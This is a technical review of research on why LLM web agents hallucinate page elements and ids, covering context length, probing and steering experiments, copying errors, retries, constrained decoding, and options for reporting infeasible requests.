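Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding text that changes neither the task nor the work it takes. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this with agents that use simulated tools in *When Refusals Fail*. They chose tasks that the models could solve without filler and that included step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. Then they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the instructions. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points, but its listed context window is 128,000 tokens, so it may not have read all the filler.

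This is the best evidence that added length can hurt an agent even when nothing important is hard to find. But random tokens are strange input, and the kind of filler mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the filler was fiction, lower with related Wikipedia articles, lower still with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Random filler also hurt performance less when placed before the instructions rather than after, at the same total length. Both comparisons are less reliable because models sometimes refused the harmful tasks, and refusals also varied with length.

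In tests outside the browser, Du and colleagues ruled out distance between the facts and the question as the only cause of lower accuracy. They put 30,000 tokens of spaces at the start of the input, so the facts came directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small open model. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral's score on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it was asked to copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone. However, Liu's results suggest that spaces may be harmful in themselves.

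A small amount of irrelevant text can also do a lot of harm. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave 400 short records to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code and increase a running count by one. A second version added a block of irrelevant text before each record and removed it from the history afterwards. At the hundredth step, this made the prompt only about 14% longer. The model lost count in all 20 runs with the irrelevant text and in none without it, but its error rate on the codes and sums hardly changed.

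Naming an element on the current page is more like copying the code than keeping count. If web agents behave the same way, distraction should make them lose their place in a task before it makes them misread an id. That would fit the loops and forgotten goals in the experiment with unrelated tasks, but Serval's evidence comes from one small model and a very artificial task. Repeating the correct count before each record reduced the number of runs with a counting error from 15 of 20 to 0 of 20.

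### When the history contains mistakes

An agent's own history can also be both relevant and harmful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their input contains their earlier errors. Gemma3 12B performed better over long runs when it saw only its most recent turns. This works when each step depends only on the latest state, but an agent might forget the goal if its instructions or early findings were cut from its input.

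Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found a similar pattern in agents that answer difficult questions by searching. These agents often gave up, or gave an unsure wrong answer, long before their context windows were full. This was generally more common in longer runs and in runs with a larger share of unproductive steps, even when the other factor was similar. Length and unproductive steps may both contribute, but hard questions cause long, unproductive runs in the first place.

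Removing text from the history gives stronger evidence, because the questions stay the same. When Xia and colleagues kept full search results only for the latest three turns, GLM-4.7's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 65.6% to 80.2%. The agent also made almost twice as many tool calls, so part of the improvement came from searching longer. Telling agents to continue after they gave up had almost no effect.

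Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, changed the content of an agent's history without changing its length. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value into a planning task and let other models take over. The new models got 66% of upcoming entries right when given a note with the right value and an explanation of the mistake, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. In another version, rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. For a web agent, deleting a failed click from the history should be safe if the click changed nothing, but deleting a click on the wrong button would hide a change that the agent may need to undo.

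These experiments suggest that length is a weak explanation for gpt-oss-20b's trouble with HTML. The same model handled a long history of mostly familiar pages, and in the padding tests the harm depended on the model and the filler. Useful history helps agents keep track of where they are in a task, while unrelated tasks and old mistakes distract them. Length may still add to the harm, particularly for small models.

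### Counting invented elements in a history

None of the agent experiments with longer histories or larger environments counted invented elements. The closest measure is in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), from which Zeng and colleagues adapted their tasks. It counted calls to nonexistent tools, and leading models made few of them, but it compared these counts across models rather than input lengths. *LongFuncEval* (2025) varied input length and found that models chose and used tools less well as the tool list, the tools' replies or the conversation grew. It left a closer analysis of the errors to future work.

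Researchers could use Enomoto and colleagues' history experiment to get the missing count of invented ids. For every not-found error, they could check whether the id appeared on an earlier page in the model's input. An id from an earlier page would be outdated, as may have happened with the "Compute" button on Wolfram Alpha, and only an id that appeared nowhere in the input would be invented. A longer history contains more outdated ids that the model could copy, so not-found errors could rise even if the model invented fewer ids and completed more tasks.

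## Measurements inside a model that invents elements

Aghzal and colleagues examined what happens inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it names a missing page element while operating live websites. They could predict many of these errors before the model began writing, and they could correct most of them, but they could not find the parts of the model or the prompt that cause them. They did not vary the length of the pages, so their study gives only indirect evidence about the effect of length.

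### What the model had in front of it

Each prompt contained the task, a simplified description of the page, a list of available actions and, after the first step, up to three earlier steps with a verdict on each. An instruction in capital letters forbade any action not on the list. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy one entry from the list, including its selector (the expression that locates the element on the page). It could change only the text to type and a short explanation.

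In the CarMax example, the selector for the "Shop" link was `//a[contains(@id, 'header-drawer-focus-start')]`, but the model wrote a selector for a search box that was not on the list. Such hallucinated actions made up 32.6% of the 2,071 actions in the study. They most often targeted something called "Search", "Explore" or "Find". One invented selector was "Search make, model, or keyword", which looks like the label of a real search box rather than an expression for locating one.

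### Predicting an invention before the model writes

As Qwen processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its internal state or activations, and each of its 28 layers adds to the values in that list. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results, and a high total predicts a hallucinated action.

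Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 others, keeping all actions from one run in the same set. At the last token of the prompt, before the model produced any output, the probe for layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it scored a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model's state at the end of the prompt therefore carries information about whether it is about to invent something. This does not show that the model has already decided to do so. The prompt includes verdicts on recent steps, and an agent that has just failed may be more likely to fail again, so the probe could be detecting past failures. It could also be detecting the length of the list or the kind of website. Aghzal and colleagues do not compare the probe with these simple predictors. A comparison with prompt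 length would be especially useful because it would show whether inventions were more common on longer pages in their data.

They also trained probes at two later points, the start of the selector field and the first token of its value. These probes did better, even in the earliest layers. By then the model has written its thought and normally the type of action, so part of the signal may come from the model's own words. For example, a thought about using the search bar, on a page without one, strongly suggests that the model will invent an element.

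Probes of this kind also work in other agents. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained them on Llama2-7B in two simulated text environments and found that they could distinguish successful steps from unsuccessful ones.

### Pushing the model toward valid actions

A probe shows only a correlation. Aghzal and colleagues used a technique called steering to test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour: they changed the model's internal state along that direction and let it continue writing.

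The formula follows from how the probe works. Before training, each number *x*ᵢ in the internal state is divided by its standard deviation σᵢ, so that numbers with a large spread don't dominate. The probe's score therefore depends on the original numbers through Σ (*w*ᵢ/σᵢ)*x*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ are the learned weights. The score falls fastest in the direction −**w**/σ. Scaled to length one, this gives the steering vector:

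**v** = −(**w**/σ) / ‖**w**/σ‖

Steering adds a multiple of it to the state, **x**′ = **x** + α**v**, where α sets the strength of the push. The fix rate is the share of hallucinated actions that become valid, and the break rate is the share of valid actions that become hallucinated. These are some of the results:

| Where the push was applied | Strength α | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
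| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5 | 10.8 |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 10 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 20 | 75.6 | 3.1 |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4 | 7.0 |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 80 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| First token of the selector's value, layer 18 | 20 | 46.3 | 10.1 |

Steering worked best in the middle of the output, after the model had written its thought. At the end of the prompt, where the probe made its early prediction, steering fixed at most 41.5%. Very strong steering ruined nearly every action.

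If the best rates held for all 2,071 actions, about 675 of them would start out hallucinated and 1,396 valid. Steering would fix 576 and break 98, leaving 197 hallucinated actions, or 9.5% of the total. In general, with an initial rate *h*, a fix rate *f* and a break rate *b*, the new rate is

*h*′ = *h*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*b*

Steering every action lowers the hallucination rate only if *h* is greater than *b*/(*f* + *b*), here 7.6%. A model that invents elements in 1% of its actions would end up at 7.1%, so steering every action makes sense only for a model that invents elements often. Weaker steering looks better even for Qwen, since α = 20 would leave a hallucination rate of 10.0% while breaking fewer than half as many valid actions.

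The 85.4% fix rate probably means 35 of 41 cases, since all the fix rates in this test are multiples of 1/41. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 93%. The rate is also the highest from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so a repeat would probably find a somewhat lower one.

A fixed action also may not be a good one, because it only has to be on the list. If steering turned the CarMax action into a click on a link to the company's careers page, that would count as a fix, even though it would replace a harmless not-found error with a wrong-element error. Aghzal and colleagues do not report whether steered agents completed more tasks.

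The direction also depends on the prompt's format. When the researchers listed the actions as numbered lines instead of JSON, a structured data format, and kept the selectors and tasks the same, the probe became much less accurate. The same steering vector fixed 58.1% of hallucinated actions, down from 85.4%, and broke the same share of valid ones. A direction that represented only "about to invent an element" should have worked equally well in both formats, so the vector probably also encodes something about how the list looks.

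### Reading the intermediate layers

In its last layer, the model turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Aghzal and colleagues used it at the point where the model starts to write the selector's value. In valid actions, the late layers settled on tokens from the page. In hallucinated ones, layers 21 to 27 settled on general labels such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the most common reading was often the Chinese word for "search", and the English word replaced it only later. An English-language page would not have supplied the Chinese word, so the model seems to have formed the concept of a search control before selecting a word for it.

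This is the study's best evidence about the source of the inventions. If a model had tried to copy `header-drawer-focus-start` and made a mistake, fragments of that string should appear in its late layers. It is less clear how many inventions look like this, because the readings show the most frequent tokens, not the number of cases.

### Looking for the parts responsible

Each layer of the model has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the state at each token separately. Earlier research on models that answer questions from documents found that hallucinations arose when the feed-forward networks outweighed the attention heads. Strengthening some heads and weakening some networks reduced the hallucinations.

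Aghzal and colleagues tried the same remedy in dozens of combinations. The best one tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Over the 2,071 actions, that would fix 60 and break 33, bringing the hallucination rate to 31.3%. A similar combination that also tripled the output of the heads in the last layer broke 27.6% of valid actions.

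They also found that disturbing a single component could make a valid action go wrong. Amplifying one feed-forward network turned a valid selector into "VAR-1" followed by a string of zeros. In other tests, `job-seekers` became `for-job-seekers`, and the class name `sc-cSUYbb hFerSt` became `sc-c13360 gZdZdZ`. These are damaged copies of real selectors, whereas the model's natural inventions are well-formed names for things that a website might have. Interfering with the components used for copying evidently produces a different kind of error from the one seen on a page like CarMax's.

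To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers took cases in which the model had started an invented selector with "Search" and added random noise to the internal states for one part of the prompt at a time. The average probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the list of actions. So the model uses the list at least to some extent when it invents an element. But the list is far longer than the task description, so adding noise to it destroys much more of the input, and the result doesn't show which property of the list leads to "Search".

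For valid actions, noise on the list changed the model's choice when the selector appeared only in the list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector earlier in the run, so it could recover the selector from its record of past actions.

Finally, Aghzal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the model's internal states into separate features that people can interpret. The features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions had no evident connection to inventing elements. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary text, lacks features for the processes inside an agent.

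### Deleting the action the model chose

If the model invents a control whenever the one it would choose is missing, removing that control should make it invent one. Aghzal and colleagues selected first steps where the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list, and ran the model again. It hallucinated an action in 38% of cases and chose another action from the list in the other 62%.

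A missing element is therefore often not enough to make this model invent one. The 38% is also hard to interpret. It is close to the 32.6% for all actions, so deletion may only have returned the model to a typical situation where it had to look for a second-best option. Aghzal and colleagues also describe deleting the action from the list but not from the description of the page. If the description still mentioned the element, some of the 38% may have been attempts to use that element rather than an invented one.

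They had hoped to trace the cause inside the model by copying internal states from one run in each pair into the other, but the runs diverged too quickly. One step after the deletion, the two versions of the agent chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases.

### Three ways length could matter

These measurements come from one small model, and the pages were as long as they happened to be. They can still help to narrow down how a longer page might lead to more invented elements, because different causes should leave different kinds of mistakes:

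| Explanation | What a longer page does | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Makes the right id harder to find among all the other text | Near misses such as `a198` for `a196`, even if the added text contains no ids |
| Interference | Adds ids that resemble the right one | Ids of other real elements, or mixtures of two ids |
| Override | Weakens the influence of the page compared with the model's own plan | Plausible controls that the page doesn't have, such as a search box |

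More than one of override, dilution and interference could operate at once. The CarMax action and the readings of "Search" in the late layers fit override, and the damaged selectors from the component tests show what dilution and interference might look like. The best evidence for those two comes from experiments in which models copy identifiers and other exact strings from their input.

### Finding and copying exact strings

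In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) gave older open models a long list of names, each paired with a number of up to five digits, and asked for the number paired with one name. LongChat-7B was right 98% of the time at 9,000 tokens but only 32% at 31,000, although its developers had designed it for 32,000. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 98% to 94%. In one failure, LongChat-7B answered 24856 instead of 24819. The model's internal score for the correct fourth digit, 1, was still high, but not the highest.

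Dilution predicts this kind of near miss, but the longer texts also contained more numbers, so interference could explain the decline just as well. Experiments with neutral filler separate the two explanations. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always found a code among 32,000 tokens of unrelated words. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of only 49.7 out of 100 for an ordinary small model searching for a seven-digit number in neutral text, but some of those texts were 16 times as long as its training texts. Dilution by neutral text seems to be a modest problem within the lengths a model was trained on.

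Interference has stronger support. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, placed four keys, each with a value, in a long text and asked small models for the value of one. Each key was a string of four words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo". With texts of 16,000 tokens, a model of a standard design was right 97.0% of the time when the keys shared no words and 70.8% when they shared three of the four. A version trained further on longer texts scored 96.8% and 67.6% at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy with dissimilar keys was almost the same at both lengths, but sharing three words lowered it by more than 26 points at each length.

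Enouen and Galhotra also examined how models find an answer in a list of 20 items. A model can look for a matching word, or work out that the item was, say, third in the list and retrieve whatever is third. All 13 models of the standard design, including Qwen2.5-7B, relied more on position than on either of the other two methods the study distinguished. If web agents do the same with a long list of elements, a slight error in position would give them the id of a neighbouring element, which would be a wrong-element error.

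Similar strings can cause errors during the copying itself. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings made of two symbols. All three often failed. They did worse on longer strings and, at a fixed length of 1,000, on strings that repeated themselves more often. Wen and colleagues argue that models copy partly by looking at the last few symbols they wrote, finding the same sequence in the input and continuing with whatever follows it there. This fails when the sequence occurs in several places.

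A user's example on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, fits this account. The model had to copy `8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1`, but its copy ended in `908abf5` instead of `908ab1`. After writing `ab`, it continued with `f5`, as in the earlier group `abf5`. WorkArena's ids could cause the same error. One of its pages has menus with the ids `a1141` and `a1176`, and a model that has written `a11` could continue with either ending. It might produce the other menu's id or a mixture such as `a1146`, which might not be on the page. How likely this is depends on how the model splits ids into tokens.

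Strings with no meaning are difficult even without near-duplicates. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, had models copy long random sequences that look like encryption keys. Qwen3-8B copied 67.2% of them without a mistake, Qwen3-4B 53.6% and Ministral-8B 42.8%. One error changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of an otherwise correct stretch. The researchers measured the model's margin at each token, meaning the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other:

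Δ = *o*(correct) − max *o*(other)

The margin was large for most tokens. Errors clustered where it was close to zero, so when the model made an error, the right token usually scored just below the one it chose. A small trained add-on that adjusts these margins raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 90.4%. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly but made occasional errors in scrambled placeholder text, where they could not rely on meaning.

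These rates overstate the danger for short element ids. If a key is 100 tokens long and each token is equally likely to be miscopied, a 67.2% success rate means that the model copies each token correctly 99.6% of the time and would copy a three-token id correctly 98.8% of the time. The risk is greater for an agent that has to reproduce a long selector, as Qwen did in the study by Aghzal and colleagues. Current frontier models should rarely miscopy a short id, since *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that they copy random strings accurately and fail mainly on repetitive ones.

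The copying experiments also contrast with the 8.9% from the component tests. Lee and colleagues adjusted the strength of LongChat-7B's attention heads too, and weakening the harmful ones by a tenth raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%. Learning a separate adjustment for each part of each head, from 50 made-up examples, raised it to 88%. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small set of specialized heads that copy information from the input to the output, and looking up a number may depend on them. If Qwen's inventions on websites were mostly failures of these heads, strengthening attention should have helped more than it did. But Aghzal and colleagues chose their multipliers by hand, and learned ones might have done better.

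### When the plan wins over the page

A model's training can override the page's contents even when the page is short. The agent on Wolfram Alpha tried to press a "Compute" button on a page with five entries. In *See and Remember* (2026), a web agent also sometimes gave dates or statistics that weren't on the page, which the paper attributes to a conflict between what the model learned in training and what the page contains.

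Longer inputs could plausibly make this worse. The model writes its thought immediately before the action, while the relevant part of a long page may be tens of thousands of tokens earlier. If more text weakens the page's influence, a thought such as "I should use the search bar" would more often determine the action. None of these studies tested this. The 2,071 actions could be used for a first check because live websites differ greatly in size. However, larger sites also differ in what they offer and how they are built, so length might not explain any difference in errors.

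The three explanations are harder to tell apart for agents that use element ids, because a model trying to use a nonexistent search box can't write "Search" as an id. It has to supply something like `a265`, which one agent made up for the column "Heavy shoulder". Such an id could be a bad copy or a pure guess, but the model's written reasoning can help show which. If the reasoning describes a real button and the id is one character off, as with `339` for `a339`, the model probably failed to copy. If it describes a button that the page lacks, the model planned the action first and then made up an id for it.

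Enomoto and colleagues could sort the not-found errors of gpt-oss-20b in this way, but they report only how many there were. They also found that a larger thinking budget suppressed such errors in Gemini, but this doesn't show what caused the errors, because extra reasoning could help a model either check an id or reconsider its plan.

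## Changing how the agent names its target

An agent that only has to write a number can't make up a selector. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal and colleagues tested how much this helps. They gave gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 104 tasks on live websites and had it write its actions in three formats. The examples below show each format on the laptop page:

| Format | What the model writes to press "Order now" | Invalid actions (%) |
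|---|---|---|
| Full action | `{"ACTION": "CLICK", "SELECTOR": "text='Order now'", "TEXT": "Order now"}` | 34.0 |
| Numbered action | `3`, if that is the button's place in a list of valid actions | 2.0 |
| Broader action set | `{"action": "click", "element_id": "196"}` | 3.0 |

An action was invalid if it did not target a real element in the DOM. The full and numbered formats allowed the same four operations (click, type, select and hover), so the drop in invalid actions from 34.0% to 2.0% comes from how much the model had to write.

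The 3.0% is harder to interpret because the broader set uses short element ids but also lets the agent search Google or open a web address. Those actions don't involve a page element, so the agent can't name a missing one when it uses them.

### What replaced the invalid actions

With the numbered list, the agent tended to pick an arbitrary entry when it was unsure, though Aghzal and colleagues do not count how often. With the broader set, it often searched or opened a direct link. Of the links it opened, 32.0% led to pages with no content. A made-up address is a similar mistake to a made-up button, but the rate of invalid actions doesn't count it.

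The agent also took 16.7% of its actions outside the website it was supposed to use. In one case it looked on Wikipedia for something it should have found on ESPN. The prompt encouraged this by allowing only a search or a direct link as the first action. Runs averaged about 7 to 12 actions, so that rule alone restricted roughly one action in ten.

Another 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page. Some of these may have been harmless, because the broader set includes an action that saves information for later. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem as gpt-5-nano. Its figure was 41.2%, and 31.2% of its direct links were dead.

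Valid actions could also be wrong. When the agent had to filter by "Safety department", it clicked a "Safety" button, which opened a page about the company's safety practices. In another run, it had to find deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park, but clicked a search result about deals at Great Adventure, a different park. With the broader set and human-written plans, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks.

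The numbered list removed 32 invalid actions from every 100. The comparison doesn't show how many of those 32 became correct.

### Checking the id and asking again

Developers can also keep the format and add a check between the model and the browser:

1. The model writes `click('a198')`.
2. The software looks for `a198` on the current page.
3. If the id is missing, the software does not send the click. It adds an error message to the prompt and calls the model again.
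4. The software checks the new action in the same way, until it finds a valid id or runs out of retries.

The main drawback of a retry is that the model has to process the page again. The agent in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, which allows up to five retries, used about 96,000 tokens per task, nearly all of them input, on web tasks that took 8 to 12 steps. A retry should therefore use around 10,000 tokens, and several times that for a WorkArena page in HTML, unless the software can reuse its earlier processing of the page.

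If the model invents an id with probability *h* on each independent attempt, a step takes 1/(1 − *h*) calls on average, which is 1.5 calls when *h* is 34% and 1.02 when it is 2%. At 34%, six attempts would all fail only 0.15% of the time. But attempts are rarely independent. If the model repeats its mistake on 90% of retries, all five retries will fail 59% of the time.

Recent models recover well from a wrong id when the right one is available. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on tasks with simulated software tools. In 24 scenarios they replaced the id in a call with one that did not exist, such as `missing_resource`, and varied the error message. Whatever the message, the models recovered in 97% to 99% of runs, even when it contained only "Operation failed." or suggested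 a wrong next step.

However, Xu and Wu planted the bad identifiers themselves, and the item the agent needed always existed. An agent that invents a search box because the page has none can't recover by looking up the right identifier. Older and smaller models may also be worse at using feedback. In 10.4% of gpt-5-nano's failures, it executed the same action more than three times.

Checking for the id before the click also makes it safe to try again, because if the id is missing, no click has happened. By contrast, if a click on "Order now" times out, the order may have gone through anyway, and a second click could buy another laptop. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking what had happened before retrying led to far fewer duplicate actions.

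The same kind of check can catch dead links. *WebOperator* opens an uncertain address in a separate tab, inspects the page and closes the tab before the agent commits to going there.

Instead of asking again, the software could substitute the most similar valid name. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tried this with small models choosing software tools by name. Accuracy on one benchmark rarely rose by more than a percentage point. On another, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 14.3% when the software matched names by shared words, but fell to 4.8% when it used a similarity score from a trained model. Substitution would correct `339` to `a339`, but the similarity between `a198` and `a196` doesn't indicate which button the agent was trying to select.

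### Allowing only valid ids

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid id. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, the software checks which tokens could come next without breaking a rule and sets the probability of all others to zero.

Suppose the laptop page has three things to click: "Add to cart" (`a195`), "Order now" (`a196`) and a "Help" link (`a210`). If each character is one token, the software allows these continuations:

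| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `a` |
| `a` | `1` or `2` |
| `a1` | `9` |
| `a19` | `5` or `6` |
| `a2` | `1` |
| `a21` | `0` |
| a complete id | the closing quotation mark |

After `a19`, the model might give `8` a probability of 60%, `6` 30% and `5` 10%. Left alone, it would most likely write `a198`, which doesn't exist. The software removes `8` and divides each remaining probability by their sum:

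*p*′(*token*) = *p*(*token*) / Σ *p*(*allowed tokens*)

The probability of `6` becomes 0.30/0.40 = 75%, and the agent will probably order the laptop. But if the model had given `5` 30% and `6` 10%, the same rule would make "Add to cart" the likely choice, replacing a click that fails with a click on the wrong button.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for a given piece of reasoning, the method generally improves answers because it moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. This holds only if the right answer is among the valid ones. If the agent has to sort by the nonexistent column "Heavy shoulder", every id the software allows is wrong.

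The token-by-token method can also produce an id to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose that after `a`, the model gives `2` a probability of 55% and `1` 45%. After `a2`, it gives `0` a high probability and `1` only 5%, while after `a1` it would almost certainly continue to `a196`. Software that always takes the most likely allowed token will write `2` and then have to finish with `a210`, because no id on the page starts with `a20`. The agent opens the help page, although the model gave `a210` a total probability of less than 3% and `a196` about 40%.

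*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each complete name and choosing the one with the best score. This takes extra computation for every candidate, which was manageable with the two to four functions in each of Qi's tasks, but a web page can have hundreds of elements.

### Valid choices that are still wrong

Qi's experiment separates invented names from wrong choices. Two small Qwen2.5 models had to call the right function in 200 tasks after reasoning for a set number of tokens, with or without a restriction to existing functions:

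| Model | Reasoning tokens | Correct, unrestricted (%) | Correct, restricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| 1.5B | 32 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| 1.5B | 256 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| 7B | 0 | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| 7B | 32 | 82.5 | 63.5 |
| 7B | 256 | 18.0 | 33.5 |

The restriction prevented the models from inventing functions, but without reasoning, the 1.5B model still chose the wrong existing function in 24.5% of tasks and the 7B model in 9.5%. With 32 tokens of reasoning, these wrong choices almost disappeared, even without the restriction.

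The restriction helped the 1.5B model most at 256 thinking tokens. Without it, the model would have invented a function in 18.0% of tasks at that length, compared with 2.5% at 32 tokens. More thinking made this model invent functions more often, whereas it seemed to help Gemini 2.5 Flash on WorkArena. Qi's models are much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no special training for long reasoning.

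At 32 tokens, the restriction lowered the 7B model's score by 19 points. The model chose the right function but supplied wrong arguments, which Qi attributes to the software inserting the function name into the model's output. A plain click needs no further arguments, but an agent filling in a form has to write text after choosing the field.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between valid and correct calls. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the required format raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct ones by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid calls did not become more accurate.

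Nobody appears to have tested the same method with gpt-oss-20b on long WorkArena pages. It would eliminate not-found errors there, whatever their cause. If the model then recovered most of the 18.8 points it lost with HTML, invented ids were probably a major cause of the loss. If it clicked more wrong elements instead, its problem was choosing the right element.

### What a silent error costs

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the damage from silent errors by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run had no failed calls, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points, although this group may differ from the rest in other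 ways.

Combining these results with those of Xu and Wu gives a rough idea of when an error message is better than a forced choice. Suppose a not-found error causes an agent to fail 2% of the tasks where it occurs, and a silent wrong choice causes it to fail 22%. To do better than the error message, constrained decoding then has to turn at least 91% of invented ids into the right one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the exact threshold means little. It would be much lower for a model that gets stuck after a failed click, because that model gains more from avoiding the failure.

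The software could also record how much of the model's probability constrained decoding removes, a warning sign that is normally hidden. In the `a198` example, constrained decoding removed 60% at one character, so the model would probably have written something else without it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found that the removed probability did not predict harm to correct refusals when it was below about 48%, but strongly predicted harm above that. An agent could stop and reconsider when the removed probability is that high. However, Lee measured only the first token, and the ids on a WorkArena page often start with the same letter, so a web agent would need to check later tokens too.

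Constrained decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities, or a provider that applies the restriction itself. It can also slow the model down, because the list of valid ids to check changes with every page. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) studies a model for Uber Eats that writes whole pages of search results as store and menu-item ids, with valid choices that change as it writes. A direct implementation of the restriction made each token take about five times as long, and the best one about 1.7 times as long. A web agent needs the restriction only for the few tokens of an id, and its pages have far fewer ids than Uber's catalogue, so the delay should be small compared with the time needed to process a long page.

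A faulty rule can also block correct actions. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the output format rules excluded the tokens needed to call a tool, so several models stopped calling tools. Similarly, if a list of valid ids omits an unlabelled button, the agent can never click it.

### Letting the agent report a missing element

Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents an action for uncertainty, such as asking for clarification or making a new plan. Adding this action may not be enough, especially alongside constrained decoding. Lee tested small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that needed one of ten tools and 200 that no tool fitted, for which the correct answer was "None". Using constrained decoding to restrict the smallest model's English answers to the ten tools or "None" raised its accuracy on requests that needed a tool by 17.0 points, but lowered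 its correct "None" answers from 65.0% to 35.5%. For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, correct "None" answers fell by 8.8 points in English and did not clearly change in Korean.

Larger models also tend to act when they should stop. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, agents could end a task if the screen contradicted the request. The test had 874 such requests and 1,800 ordinary ones, all with phone screenshots:

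| Model | Set-up | Stopped correctly (%) | Correct on ordinary requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Standard | 1.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 | Told to check first | 48.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 11.5 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told to check first | 42.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Standard | 7.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Told to check first | 36.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Told to check first, with steering | 71.4 | 76.4 |

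Instructing models to check whether the request was possible helped a lot and did little harm to performance on ordinary requests. GPT-5 still failed to stop in about half of the impossible cases, and some models mentioned the problem in their reasoning but clicked anyway. For Qwen, the researchers therefore also changed the model's internal state to favour stopping. Unlike the steering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, this change took effect only when the model's state resembled those recorded for impossible requests, so it interfered less with ordinary ones. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) also found that models comply with requests the screen contradicts, and suggests training them on contrasting examples instead.

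False rejections are a bigger problem when impossible requests are rare. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) uses a separate model call to decide whether a request is possible. One version correctly rejected 68.5% of 54 impossible requests, compared with 38.9% for the best earlier system, and wrongly rejected 3.3% of 510 possible ones. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were impossible, this version would correctly reject about 7 and wrongly reject about 33. In a fifteen-step run where every step was possible, checking each step would produce at least one false rejection about 40% of the time, assuming errors were independent.

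How much a false report matters depends on what happens next. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent can call `report_infeasible`, but this ends the run. That makes sense if the user has asked for something that doesn't exist, but not if a button is just further down the page. *LookAgain* (2026) has a narrower option, which lets the part of the system that locates elements report that it failed and explain why.

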